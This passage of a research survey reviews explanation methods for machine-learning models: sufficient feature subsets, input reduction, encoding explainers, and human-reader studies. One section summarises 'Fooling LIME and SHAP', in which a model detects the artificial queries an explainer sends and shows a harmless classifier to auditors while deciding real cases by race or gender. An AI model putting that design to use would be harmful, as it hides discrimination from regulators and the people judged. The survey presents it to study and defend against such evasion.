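| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.77 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.72 |
| Random ranking | 0.006 | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.20 |

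SHAP estimates the words' Shapley values. Beam search still does better than LIME on the share of words removed, but this score is closely related to comprehensiveness. On the clue tests, beam search found more of the clue words than LIME when only one label had an added sentence (92 per cent against 84), but fewer when both labels had one (67 per cent against 72). The results for replaced words are harder to interpret, because a model could learn to rely on only some of the clues.

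These results suggest that optimising the score does little harm, since beam search remains about as good as LIME at finding known causes. They don't show that a higher score helps a reader find those causes. Zhou and Shah point out that a search can't optimise for the planted clues, because it can't access them. But researchers can plant only simple clues, and a method that finds an added sentence may still miss the reasons a model learns from ordinary data. Zhou and Shah therefore recommend also measuring whether explanations improve a practical task, such as finding a model's errors.

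Researchers can also use known answers to test the scores themselves. *F-Fidelity* (2024) starts with one explanation method and degrades it in steps by adding random noise, so the correct ranking of the versions is known in advance. This shows whether a score detects noise, but not whether it detects that a search has fitted an explanation to the score. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends such tests to explanations written as sentences. It edits language models so that the faithful explanation is known, then measures how often each score rates that explanation above an unfaithful one.

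### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on large language models has mostly compared searches with aims other than explanation. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) shortens prompts to improve a model's performance on a task. Its simplest search goes through the prompt, removes any token whose removal improves performance, and repeats until no removal helps. This local search was a strong baseline on a problem where attribution methods failed. That is consistent with the success of local search in 2021, but a prompt that improves performance need not explain any particular answer.

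*MaxShapley* (2025) is a method for identifying which retrieved documents contributed to an answer by a search engine built on a language model. It splits the answer into key points and has a language model judge how well each document supports each point. On the MuSiQue dataset, with GPT-4.1 nano, the standard sampling method KernelSHAP needed at least 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to match the known relevant documents equally well. However, a document can support a point without having caused the model to make it.

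*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six language models, but with only seven prompts. It cautions that results depend on how the test removes words, so comparisons need to remove them in the same way.

Exact search has become practical for a related problem, finding the logical formula that best describes what activates a single neuron. The exact search in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) takes about as long as an ordinary beam search, though beam searches guided by a good estimate are faster.

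None of these four works repeats the 2021 experiment on large language models, so they don't show whether its ranking of methods still holds. Parallel Local Search may well do worse on long prompts with the same budget. An explanation limited to 5 per cent of a 5,000-word prompt can contain 250 words, and a search that usually swaps one word per query can't replace even half of its random starting set in 100 queries. Larger units would make the search easier. With ten retrieved documents as the features, there are only 1,024 possible sets, and a program could try them all.

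## Tests in which short, strong explanations mislead

A short explanation can do well on the score used to search for it and still give readers a false idea of the model. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, mostly by comparing explanations with people's answers or with a cause the researchers had built into the model.

### Explanations that mean nothing to people

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes input reduction, which shortens a question by repeatedly removing the word that matters least to the model's answer, for as long as the answer stays the same. In one example, the model was asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and found the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", in an accompanying paragraph. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model still gave the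 same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

The researchers used three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about a picture (VQA), and judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). They shortened only the question or the second sentence, so the models always had the full paragraph, picture or first sentence. Crowd workers then tried the same tasks with the full or the shortened text. The models had got every example right.

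| Task | Human score, full text | Human score, shortened text | Human score, shortened text after the remedy | Words left, before and after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 | 2.3 → 5.0 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 | 1.5 → 2.2 (all SNLI) |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 | |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 | |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 | 2.3 → 2.9 |

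The shortened SQuAD questions also looked almost random. Workers preferred them only 54 per cent of the time over questions shortened to the same length by random deletion.

In another example, a paragraph says where two American football teams practised, and the question asks about the Broncos. The process removes "Broncos" first because doing so barely affects the model's confidence. The question is then unanswerable, but the model's confidence stays high for several more deletions. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure about an incomplete question.

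As a remedy, the researchers trained the models further, rewarding them for answering full questions correctly and for spreading their probability evenly across the possible answers to shortened ones. The models' accuracy on full questions hardly changed. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", which a person can understand. People's accuracy on shortened examples improved most on SQuAD, but it was still far lower than on full questions, and on one kind of SNLI example it fell slightly. Training on randomly shortened questions did not help. These results come from recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models.

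Image classifiers behave similarly. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the search for sufficient input subsets to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. On average, fewer than 5 per cent of the pixels were enough for 99 per cent confidence. Four people shown only 5 per cent of the pixels in each of 100 such images named the right class 19 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A network trained on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, needed an average of 9 per cent of the image for 90 per cent confidence. The pixels sufficient for "pizza" were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and those for "traffic light" included sky.

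Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a model finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. To test whether the patterns were real, they trained new networks on only the chosen pixels and tested them on the chosen pixels of other images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Original network, full images | Original network, chosen 5% | New networks, chosen 5% | New networks, random 5% |
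|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

They conclude that the chosen pixels are valid statistical patterns in the dataset, so better training data is needed. The results for random pixels support part of this, because even an arbitrary 5 per cent of an image lets a network do five times as well as guessing. But the rest of the accuracy may come from the positions of the chosen pixels, which may reveal the original network's decision because it saw the whole image when the search chose them. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that retrained models can learn from the locations of removed features in this way. This would explain why the new networks are almost exactly as accurate as the originals, although the experiment doesn't test it. A second ResNet18, trained on full images from a different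 random start, classified the first one's chosen pixels with only 26 per cent accuracy.

Two remedies helped to some extent. Averaging several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident decision, as did randomly blanking a fifth of the pixels during training and testing. Blanking lowered accuracy by 1 to 2.6 percentage points on ordinary images but raised it by 5 to 6.3 points on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. Carter and colleagues treat larger pixel subsets as a sign of success because people classify them more accurately, but larger subsets also make the explanations longer.

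It is debatable whether the model or the explanation is at fault in these cases. The explanation "did" correctly describes how the model responds when that word is the whole question, and a model that is confident about such a question is defective. Carter and colleagues argue that a faithful method should return nonsense when a model relies on nonsense, and that a method biased towards sensible-looking results would hide the problem.

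But a reader will probably take "did" as the reason for the answer to the full question. That implies a rule that the model answers "Colorado Springs experiments" to every question about the paragraph that contains "did". The rule is wrong if the model correctly answers "How much did Astor invest?" The explanation is strong for one input that nobody would submit, but its precision over real questions is probably low, so the fault is in how the search measured strength.

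### Inputs unlike the training data

A question reduced to "did" is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the data the model was trained on. Most deletion scores use such inputs. Hase and colleagues accept that removing words changes the model's output, but they object that the output for an unfamiliar input may depend on chance factors in training, such as the random starting weights, while readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

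One example is a model trained to label single words as favourable or unfavourable. A test measures a word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder that never appeared in training and recording how far the probability of "favourable" falls. Suppose two versions of the model both give "great" a 0.95 probability of being favourable, but one gives the placeholder 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2. The importance of "great" is then 0.05 in the first version and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

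They compared five ways of removing a word:

- deleting it and closing the gap
- replacing it with a placeholder
- setting its numerical representation to zero
- stopping the network from attending to it
- filling the gap with plausible words and averaging over the results.

Researchers compared ways of removing words from a model's input. They removed the same randomly chosen 20, 50 or 80 per cent of words with each method, using texts from two datasets, and measured how far accuracy fell. A smaller fall suggested that the shortened texts were less unfamiliar to the model. Accuracy fell least when words were replaced with placeholders or attention to them was blocked. On film reviews, setting the words' representations to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than using placeholders.

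Filling the gap with plausible words often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method, but accuracy may be misleading here. Replacing "great" with "dull" produces an ordinary review with a different correct label. A model that labels the new review correctly then counts as wrong because its answer is compared with the original label, even though the input is familiar.

Hase and colleagues trained some models on both full texts and shortened ones, which kept the original label and 5 to 50 per cent of the words. This Counterfactual Training almost removed the differences between the methods they tested it with. It raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

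It also made many explanations score worse. For the explanations that Parallel Local Search found, comprehensiveness fell from 72.8 to 47.8 on BoolQ and from 56.3 to 38.7 on Evidence Inference. Sufficiency worsened from −1.7 to 14.2 on SNLI but changed little on the other datasets. Hase and colleagues suggest that the earlier scores were inflated, because on unfamiliar inputs it is easier to find a set of words that pushes the model's confidence to 0 or 1. This is plausible, but the scores of differently trained models are hard to compare.

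Counterfactual Training also requires the ability to train the model. The resulting explanations describe the new model, not the one that may already be in use, and Hase and colleagues don't claim that the method removes every effect of the random start. It also conflicts with the remedy of Feng and colleagues, because it teaches the model to make its best guess from a few words, while theirs teaches the model to be unsure when a search has removed too many. The same fragment could therefore pass as an explanation after one kind of training and fail after the other.

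### Selections that carry the answer

An explanation can also reveal the decision through the choice of features instead of their values. The loan model approves an application if A and B hold or if C and D hold. Suppose an explainer shows only the applicant's income entry if the model approved her and only her debt entry if it refused her. A reader who notices this pattern can predict the decision for all 16 combinations of features without reading the entry. A reader who considers only the value shown, and guesses the likelier decision for it, is right for 11. The other five can be predicted correctly only because the choice of entry encodes the decision.

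Some explainers learn such codes without anyone intending it. In methods such as L2X and INVASE, one neural network sees the whole input and picks a few features, and a second network predicts the label from those features. The two networks are trained together to make correct predictions. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that, if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on explanation size never needs more than one feature per input. Handwritten digits have 784 pixels and ten classes, so the first network can signal each digit by picking a different pixel position.

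To detect this, Jethani and colleagues developed EVAL-X, the evaluator that Hsia and colleagues later tested. It is trained on randomly chosen features, so it cannot learn a code. They also built an explainer, REAL-X, whose second network is likewise trained on random selections. BASE-X is a control that resembles REAL-X but trains both networks together. The results on handwritten digits were as follows.

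| Explainer | Accuracy of its own second network | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X showed one pixel per image. From that pixel, its own second network predicted the digit almost perfectly, but EVAL-X did little better than guessing. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X suggests that joint training was responsible for this discrepancy. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time.

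A subtler kind of code occurs when one feature determines which other feature matters. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example with three inputs, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. With probability 0.9, the label equals a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. An explainer that shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 lets a reader predict the label with 90 per cent accuracy. But the value of a alone predicts the label with only 70 per cent accuracy, because half the time the label depends on b. The other 20 points come from c, which the explanation never shows but reveals through its choice of input.

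Puli and colleagues call an explanation encoding if the explainer's choice of features gives information about the label beyond what the values of those features give. They measure this extra information, multiply it by a penalty, and subtract the result from the EVAL-X score to get STRIPE-X. With their penalty of 20, the scores for the example are as follows (higher is better).

| What the explainer shows | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
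|---|---|---|
| always c | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| always a | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| a if c is 1, b if c is 0 | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| c, together with a or b as c dictates | −0.33 | −0.33 |

EVAL-X gives its best score to the non-encoding explanation, which has two features. But if explanations can have only one feature, the encoding explanation scores best. A size limit can therefore make an explainer omit a feature that affects its selection. Puli and colleagues found that this happened with REAL-X. When limited to one feature, it matched the encoding pattern on at least 80 per cent of simulated inputs. On pictures in which a colour determined which of two animals set the label, it always showed an animal instead of the colour.

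The STRIPE-X score ranked every encoding explanation built for the test below the non-encoding ones. This ranking is guaranteed only if the penalty is large enough and the estimates are accurate, but a large penalty also magnifies errors in the estimates. STRIPE-X also detected encoding in word lists that Llama 3 produced to explain its own labels for film reviews.

If a set of features is truly sufficient, the choice of those features can't encode extra information about the decision, because their values already determine it. The risk of encoding grows as the required precision falls and the explainer has more freedom to choose different features for different inputs.

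### Several explanations, of which the reader sees one

For the applicant with all four features, the explanation {A, B} (high income and low debt) contains no code, but it can still mislead her because {C, D} (a guarantor and long employment) is an equally good explanation.

She may wrongly conclude that she would lose the loan if she lost her high income, whatever else she has. She would then overlook the risk of releasing her guarantor. If she releases the guarantor and her income later falls, she has neither complete pair left, and the model would reject her application. If she had known about {C, D}, she might have kept the guarantor as a safeguard.

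The choice between equal explanations can also mislead someone who compares cases. If two identical applicants receive different pairs, they may suspect that the lender treated them differently. A lender that wants to avoid discussing length of employment, which tends to rise with age, could always show {A, B}. Every explanation would be correct, but an auditor who read only these would never learn that employment can secure a loan.

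Explanations of refusals mislead more. Consider an applicant who has none of the four features. The model refuses her because neither pair is complete. Lacking one feature from each pair is enough for a refusal, so there are four smallest sufficient explanations: she lacks A and C, A and D, B and C, or B and D. Suppose the lender tells her that her low income and lack of a guarantor were enough for a refusal. She raises her income, finds a guarantor and applies again. The model refuses her again because she now has only one feature from each pair.

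The other three explanations fail in the same way, because changing everything on any one list leaves her with only one feature from each pair. She would get the loan with A and B together, or C and D together, but neither combination appears among the explanations of her refusal. She therefore cannot learn from a sufficient set for a refusal what would be enough for approval.

One remedy is to give Darwiche and Hirth's complete reason, which here is that neither pair is complete. For larger models, the complete reason can be too long to list. With ten pairs instead of two, an applicant with no features would have 1,024 smallest explanations of her refusal, but only ten smallest edits that lead to approval, one for each pair. A few counterfactual edits are therefore more useful than any number of sufficient sets to someone who wants to know what to change.

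Experiments by Carter and colleagues show that the choice of search can create a false pattern across many explanations. When they mapped the sufficient pixels for their ResNet20 network on CIFAR-10, the pixels clustered along the bottom border of the images because of how the search broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. A faster, gradient-based search found different subsets, which clustered around the edges. The subsets from both searches were sufficient, so the maps show where some sufficient pixels lie, but the first map isn't evidence that the network relies especially on the bottom of the picture. Running a second search with a different tie-breaking rule is an easy check, although agreement between the two searches doesn't rule out further explanations.

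### Models built to deceive the explainer

In the cases so far, nobody was trying to mislead anyone. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, consider a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and knows that a regulator will examine it with one of these two methods. Both methods query the model on artificial variants of real records, and the variants often look different from real records. The company can therefore build a model in three parts:

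1. A detector judges whether a record is real or artificial.
2. If the record is real, a biased classifier decides it.
3. If the record is artificial, a harmless classifier decides it.

Slack and colleagues tested this on data about criminal defendants (COMPAS), American communities and German borrowers. For the defendants and communities, the biased classifier used only race, and the harmless one used a made-up feature unrelated to race. For the borrowers, the biased classifier used only gender, and the harmless one used the size of loan payments relative to income. The detector was a random forest trained on real records and artificial variants of them.

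| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Agreement with the biased classifier, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German borrowers | 91% | 85% | 80% |

"Fooled" means that the harmless feature replaced the sensitive one at the top of the explanation for a test record. In one COMPAS explanation from LIME, the weight of race went from −0.42 to 0, while the weight of the harmless, made-up feature went from 0 to 0.42. The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased classifier on every real test record. The models built to fool SHAP made some different decisions, because the detector misclassified some real records as artificial and the harmless classifier then decided them.

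The attack was less successful against SHAP when the harmless classifier used two made-up features, working 67 per cent of the time on COMPAS and 71 per cent on the communities data. Against LIME, it worked well only when the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was above about 0.8. Changing LIME's distance measure or the width of its neighbourhood did not affect the attack. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a regulator benefits from not announcing which method it will use.

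LIME's explanations were accurate for the artificial records it sampled, but the regulator wrongly assumed that they also held for real people. Testing the explanations on real records would expose the deception. In the COMPAS data, 51.4 per cent of the defendants are African American, and the biased classifier uses only race, so predictions from an unrelated made-up feature would agree with its decisions about half the time.

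Another remedy is to explain the model using only real records, as in the method of Marques-Silva and colleagues, which finds rules with no exceptions in a fixed sample. If the model labels that sample, the detector has no artificial records to recognise, and race alone separates the defendants given one label from those given the other. A search for the smallest explanation would therefore return a single feature, and with enough varied records that feature would be race. Both remedies require the regulator to have real records that represent the people the model will judge.

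Researchers are still developing defences built into the explainers. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one against this attack on LIME and SHAP. A regulator can't assume that a defence against a known attack will also stop a company that designs its model to evade that defence.

### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

A model may also rely on an accidental clue in its training data. Carter and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, because dermatologists tended to include a ruler when they already suspected cancer. People often use explanations to catch such shortcuts, and researchers can test how well this works by planting a shortcut in the training data.

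Zhou and Shah planted clue words in film reviews, so they knew which words to look for in the explanations. Someone examining an unfamiliar model has to notice the clue in the explanation and also recognise it as a problem.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder situation in which the user of an explanation does not know what spurious signal the model relies on. They altered datasets so that the resulting models verifiably relied on a planted signal, then tested three kinds of explanation: weights on input features, measures of how far the model relies on a named concept, and rankings of the most influential training examples. All three were ineffective at revealing the signal, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

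Some of these failures come from the form of the explanation. A blur affects every part of a background, so no short list of patches can describe it, and the same is true of a sepia tint. A better search over patches would not help, because "blurred" is not one of the features it can select. A method that measures reliance on named concepts can measure reliance on blur only if someone thinks to test for it.

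Adebayo and colleagues also found that feature weights sometimes indicated that a model depended on the planted signal when it did not. Such false alarms make it hard to act on a warning. Suppose one model in ten uses a shortcut, and explanations flag 80 per cent of those models and 30 per cent of the others. Among 100 models, they would flag 8 correctly and 27 wrongly.

These experiments did not focus on searches for the shortest strong explanation, so they are indirect evidence about such searches. A set of features proven sufficient for a decision would not cause quite the same kind of false alarm, but it could still omit a shortcut if other features were also sufficient.

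*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion for some methods. It compares explanations of models that rely on a planted signal with explanations of models that don't, and measures whether the explanations contain any information that could distinguish the two kinds of model. This is easier than judging a single model, as a user must, because the user has no clean version to compare it with.

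## Studies with human readers

Researchers who limit an explanation to a few features assume that readers find short explanations more useful than long ones. They can test this by measuring how well readers predict the model's decisions, or by asking readers which explanations they prefer. The two methods can give different results, because readers may like an explanation that doesn't help them predict those decisions.

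### Predicting a model from rules and weighted sums

Ribeiro and colleagues compared Anchors rules with LIME's weighted sums in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students tried to predict the output of models that classify people by income or risk of re-arrest. They first saw ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then two. At each stage they predicted the output for ten new people, and answered "I don't know" unless they were very confident. Each student used rules for one dataset and weighted sums for the other. A similar test with one stage of explanations used a model that answers questions about a picture.

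The table gives the results in per cent. Precision here is the share of the students' predictions that were right, excluding "I don't know" answers. The last two columns show precision multiplied by the share of questions attempted, which is roughly the share of all questions that students answered correctly.

| Task and explanations seen | Precision, LIME | Precision, Anchors | Attempted, LIME | Attempted, Anchors | Correct overall, LIME | Correct overall, Anchors |
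|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 43.1 | 61 | 43 |
| Income, two | 89.9 | 87.4 | 78.5 | 62.3 | 71 | 54 |
| Re-arrest, one | 98.1 | 97.8 | 55.4 | 24.6 | 54 | 24 |
| Re-arrest, two | 72.9 | 95.8 | 63.1 | 45.4 | 46 | 43 |
| First picture | 57.5 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 31.9 | 41 | 30 |
| Second picture | 76.3 | 98.9 | 54.2 | 27.3 | 41 | 27 |

Students with rules were clearly more precise than students with weighted sums in four of the six comparisons and about as precise in the other two. They were also faster in all six, taking 4 to 19 seconds per prediction, compared with 9 to 38 seconds for students with weighted sums.

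But students with weighted sums made more correct predictions in every comparison, because they attempted more questions. They also made many more mistakes. On the first picture, they were wrong on about 30 per cent of all questions, compared with 2 per cent for students with rules. A rule includes the conditions under which it applies, so a reader knows when to say "I don't know". This is an advantage if mistakes are serious, but less so if the reader has to predict every case. On the re-arrest data, students attempted 63.5 per cent of the questions before seeing any explanation and were right on 83.1 per cent of those, or about 53 per cent of all questions. After seeing one rule, they predicted only 24 per cent correctly.

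The study compares two forms of explanation and doesn't test the effect of length. LIME's sums had at most five terms, and the rules had one to five conditions.

### Longer rules, new concepts and repeated terms

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues tested length directly by writing lists of if-then rules and changing one property at a time. The rules described which meals an alien would like under various conditions, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants could see the rules during all three tasks: choosing a meal the rules would recommend, checking a suggested meal, and judging whether changing one condition would alter the alien's satisfaction.

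Lage and colleagues recruited 450 people online for three experiments and analysed data from the 191 who answered enough practice questions correctly. One experiment varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each line's conclusion (2 or 5). Another varied the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5). The third varied how often each condition appeared in the rules (2 to 5 times).

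A new concept combines several conditions into one idea. In the loan model, for example, a rule list could define "financially secure" as having high income and low debt, then approve anyone who is financially secure. This makes the concept explicit, whereas writing "if income is high and debt is low, approve" leaves it implicit.

| Addition to the rules | Extra seconds per answer | Increase in rated difficulty (scale of 1 to 5) |
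|---|---|---|
| One line | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| One term in each conclusion | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| One new concept | 5.9 | 0.25 |
| One repetition of the conditions | 0.9 | 0.07 |

Going from two lines to ten added about 8 seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. Lage and colleagues ran 33 statistical tests, so they required stronger evidence from each. By that standard, only new concepts clearly slowed people down. Lines, terms and new concepts all made the rules feel harder to use. None of the four additions clearly affected accuracy.

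Readers also took about 8 seconds longer with explicit concepts than with implicit ones. Lage and colleagues found this surprising, because one might expect a definition to make the rules easier to follow. Searches that shorten explanations by introducing new terms may therefore make them slower to use, since a reader has to look up each definition.

The type of question mattered more than the length of the rules. Readers took 14 to 20 seconds longer to judge the effect of a change than to choose a meal. Their odds of answering correctly were also lower, at about a fifth of the odds for choosing a meal in the experiment on length and about half in the other two. Refused loan applicants ask this harder type of question when they want to know what to change.

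These results probably underestimate the difficulty for ordinary readers, because the analysis left out more than half of the people recruited. The rules also described the system completely, so the experiment didn't test how people cope with rules that have exceptions.

### Small transparent models and missed errors

In *Anchors* and the alien experiments, readers succeeded if they gave the same answer as the system. People who use a model to make decisions also need to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total.

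Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either shown or hidden. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predicted prices, so differences among those four groups could come only from how the model was presented.

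After ten practice apartments, participants who were given a model guessed its prediction for each of twelve new ones. They then saw the prediction and estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. This supports using short explanations when the goal is to help people predict a model's output. But on ordinary apartments, these people didn't follow the model's predictions significantly more closely than other participants did, although doing so would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were. People who saw a model's weights were also less likely to correct its mistakes on the two unusual apartments.

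Three further experiments examined why this happened:

- **Lower prices.** Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues scaled the prices down to typical American levels, and the results were much the same.
- **Guessing first.** When participants estimated each price before seeing the model, those who saw its weights were better at correcting its mistakes than in the first two experiments.
- **Pointing out the unusual apartments.** When a note drew attention to the strange combination of rooms, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

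Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from noticing the odd number of bathrooms. The third and fourth experiments fit this account. So does an unplanned analysis, in which people who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's predictions than everyone else, including people who saw no weights.

The explanations in this study were as strong as possible, because the weights fully determined the predictions. Even so, the explanations made errors harder to spot. Readers can know why a model predicted a price without knowing whether the price is right. A simple note about unusual inputs was more useful for judging that.

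### Showing a sequence of explanations

The smallest sufficient set may contain too little for a reader to judge a model. *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations* (Luss and Dhurandhar, 2021) gives the example of a text classifier that labels an empty document as being about cars. Input reduction can then remove every word from a text that the classifier has labelled as being about cars.

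The method returns a sequence of explanations. It starts with the complete input and removes or weakens features in small steps, and the model must still give the original label at every step. Each explanation uses only features from the previous one, so a reader can see what remains as the input shrinks.

Thirty-seven people from quantitative fields took part in a test of the method on images of handwritten digits. They saw a digit and explanations from two networks, one 99.9 per cent accurate and the other 60.2 per cent. The networks had given the digit different labels, such as 6 and 5, and participants had to say which network had predicted the 6 or answer that they couldn't tell. Each person answered ten questions for each of three methods.

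| Explanation | Correct answers | Participants who found it most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of shrinking sets | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| LIME | 43.5% | 24.3% |
| One small sufficient set (CEM-PP) | 41.1% | 35.1% |

The sequence did significantly better than both alternatives (p = 0.002 against LIME and 0.004 against CEM-PP). People answered "cannot tell" most often with LIME, so part of the difference from LIME may come from their willingness to answer.

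This result suggests that a reader can benefit from more than the smallest set. However, the task was to match explanations to existing predictions, not to predict a model's output on new inputs. The experiment also didn't test showing one medium-sized explanation on its own, so it can't show whether the benefit came from seeing a sequence or from seeing more of the digit.

### Simplicity in explanations of causes

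Psychologists have studied people's preference for simple explanations mainly by asking about the causes of events. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, describe a 2007 study by Lombrozo in which participants chose either one disease or two to explain a pair of symptoms. When they had no information about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease. Giving participants that information weakened the preference but didn't remove it. When they were told outright that the two-disease explanation was more likely, they chose it.

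People who prefer one disease to two as an explanation could want fewer causes overall or fewer unexplained causes. Pacer and Lombrozo designed cases in which these two preferences conflict. In one case, two diseases together caused an alien's symptoms. Participants could say that the alien had developed the two diseases independently, or that a third disease had caused both. The second explanation has more causes (three instead of two) but fewer unexplained ones (one instead of two).

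In the first experiment, with 36 participants after exclusions, 83 per cent of those who saw this case chose the explanation with the third disease. Other participants saw a case in which the longer explanation only added an earlier cause to a chain, so both explanations left one cause unexplained. Of these participants, 44 per cent chose the longer explanation, which is close to an even split.

In the second experiment, the 291 participants included in the analysis first saw how often the diseases occurred together in 120 aliens. Even when independent diseases were three times as frequent in the sample as the common cause, people chose the common cause more often than the evidence justified. On average, they behaved as if they had given it a probability of 0.69 before seeing any evidence.

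This preference also affected memory. People who chose the common cause when the evidence didn't favour it later overestimated how many aliens had fitted that explanation. A third experiment, with 168 participants in the analysis, varied whether people chose an explanation before or after estimating the numbers. The distortion was larger when they chose first, so making the choice seems to have contributed to it.

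These experiments didn't involve models, but their findings may also apply to explanations of models. Counting the features in an explanation may be a poor measure of how simple it seems, because people preferred three connected causes to two separate ones. Someone who has accepted a neat explanation of a model may also misremember its past decisions as fitting that explanation better than they did. Testing the explanation against a written record of decisions would avoid this problem.

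### How much detail people want

People often prefer explanations of automated decisions that give more detail than the shortest one. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between explanations with three features and six features, for targeted advertisements and loan applications.

In the first study, with 216 respondents, people preferred explanations with six features for both advertisements and loans. According to the fitted model, if two explanations differed only in length, an average respondent would choose the longer one about 66 per cent of the time for advertisements and 72 per cent for loans. A second study, with 960 respondents, covered approved and refused applications for small and large loans. People significantly preferred six features in all cases except refusals of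 small loans.

People generally preferred lists of important features to counterfactual explanations. There was no significant difference for refused loans, perhaps because a refused applicant has more reason to ask what would have led to approval.

*An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, by Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, tested even shorter explanations. In early 2024, 280 people rated explanations of a credit-risk model, each mentioning one, two or three features. They found fewer than 75 per cent of the one-feature explanations understandable, compared with over 80 per cent of those with two or three features. Explanations with two features were understandable slightly more often than those with three. But people judged one feature to be enough detail in only about 35 per cent of ratings, compared with 50 per cent for two features and 60 per cent for three.

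The best length also depended on the form of the explanation. Simple lists of reasons became more understandable with each added feature, while ratings of ordinary counterfactual explanations barely changed. More complicated sentences, which combined a change that would not alter the decision with another change, became less understandable.

The kind of extra detail in an explanation may matter more than the amount. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) explained conclusions that a logical reasoning system had drawn about weather and illegal activity at sea. They removed different kinds of information from its chain of reasoning and asked people to rate pairs of explanations on five questions, such as whether an explanation was satisfying or complete. The analysis covered 111 members of the public, and five defence experts took part separately.

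The longer explanation scored significantly higher on all five questions in 10 of 18 comparisons, although Blom and colleagues used a lenient threshold for significance (0.1 instead of the usual 0.05). People particularly valued the general rules that connected the facts to the conclusion. They didn't value restatements of facts or obvious statements, such as "35 degrees Celsius is greater than 25". In the comparison that added only logical steps and restatements, 65 per cent said the longest version contained no additional helpful information. The experts also complained about repetition.

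### Liking an explanation and understanding the model

None of these three studies tested whether people could predict a decision from the explanation they preferred. Ramon and colleagues wrote their explanations for invented customers, so there was no real model to check them against. They also asked which explanation the customer would prefer, which is only indirect evidence of what the respondents wanted themselves. Blom and colleagues derived each pair of explanations from the same chain of reasoning and acknowledge that they measured preferences, not whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision.

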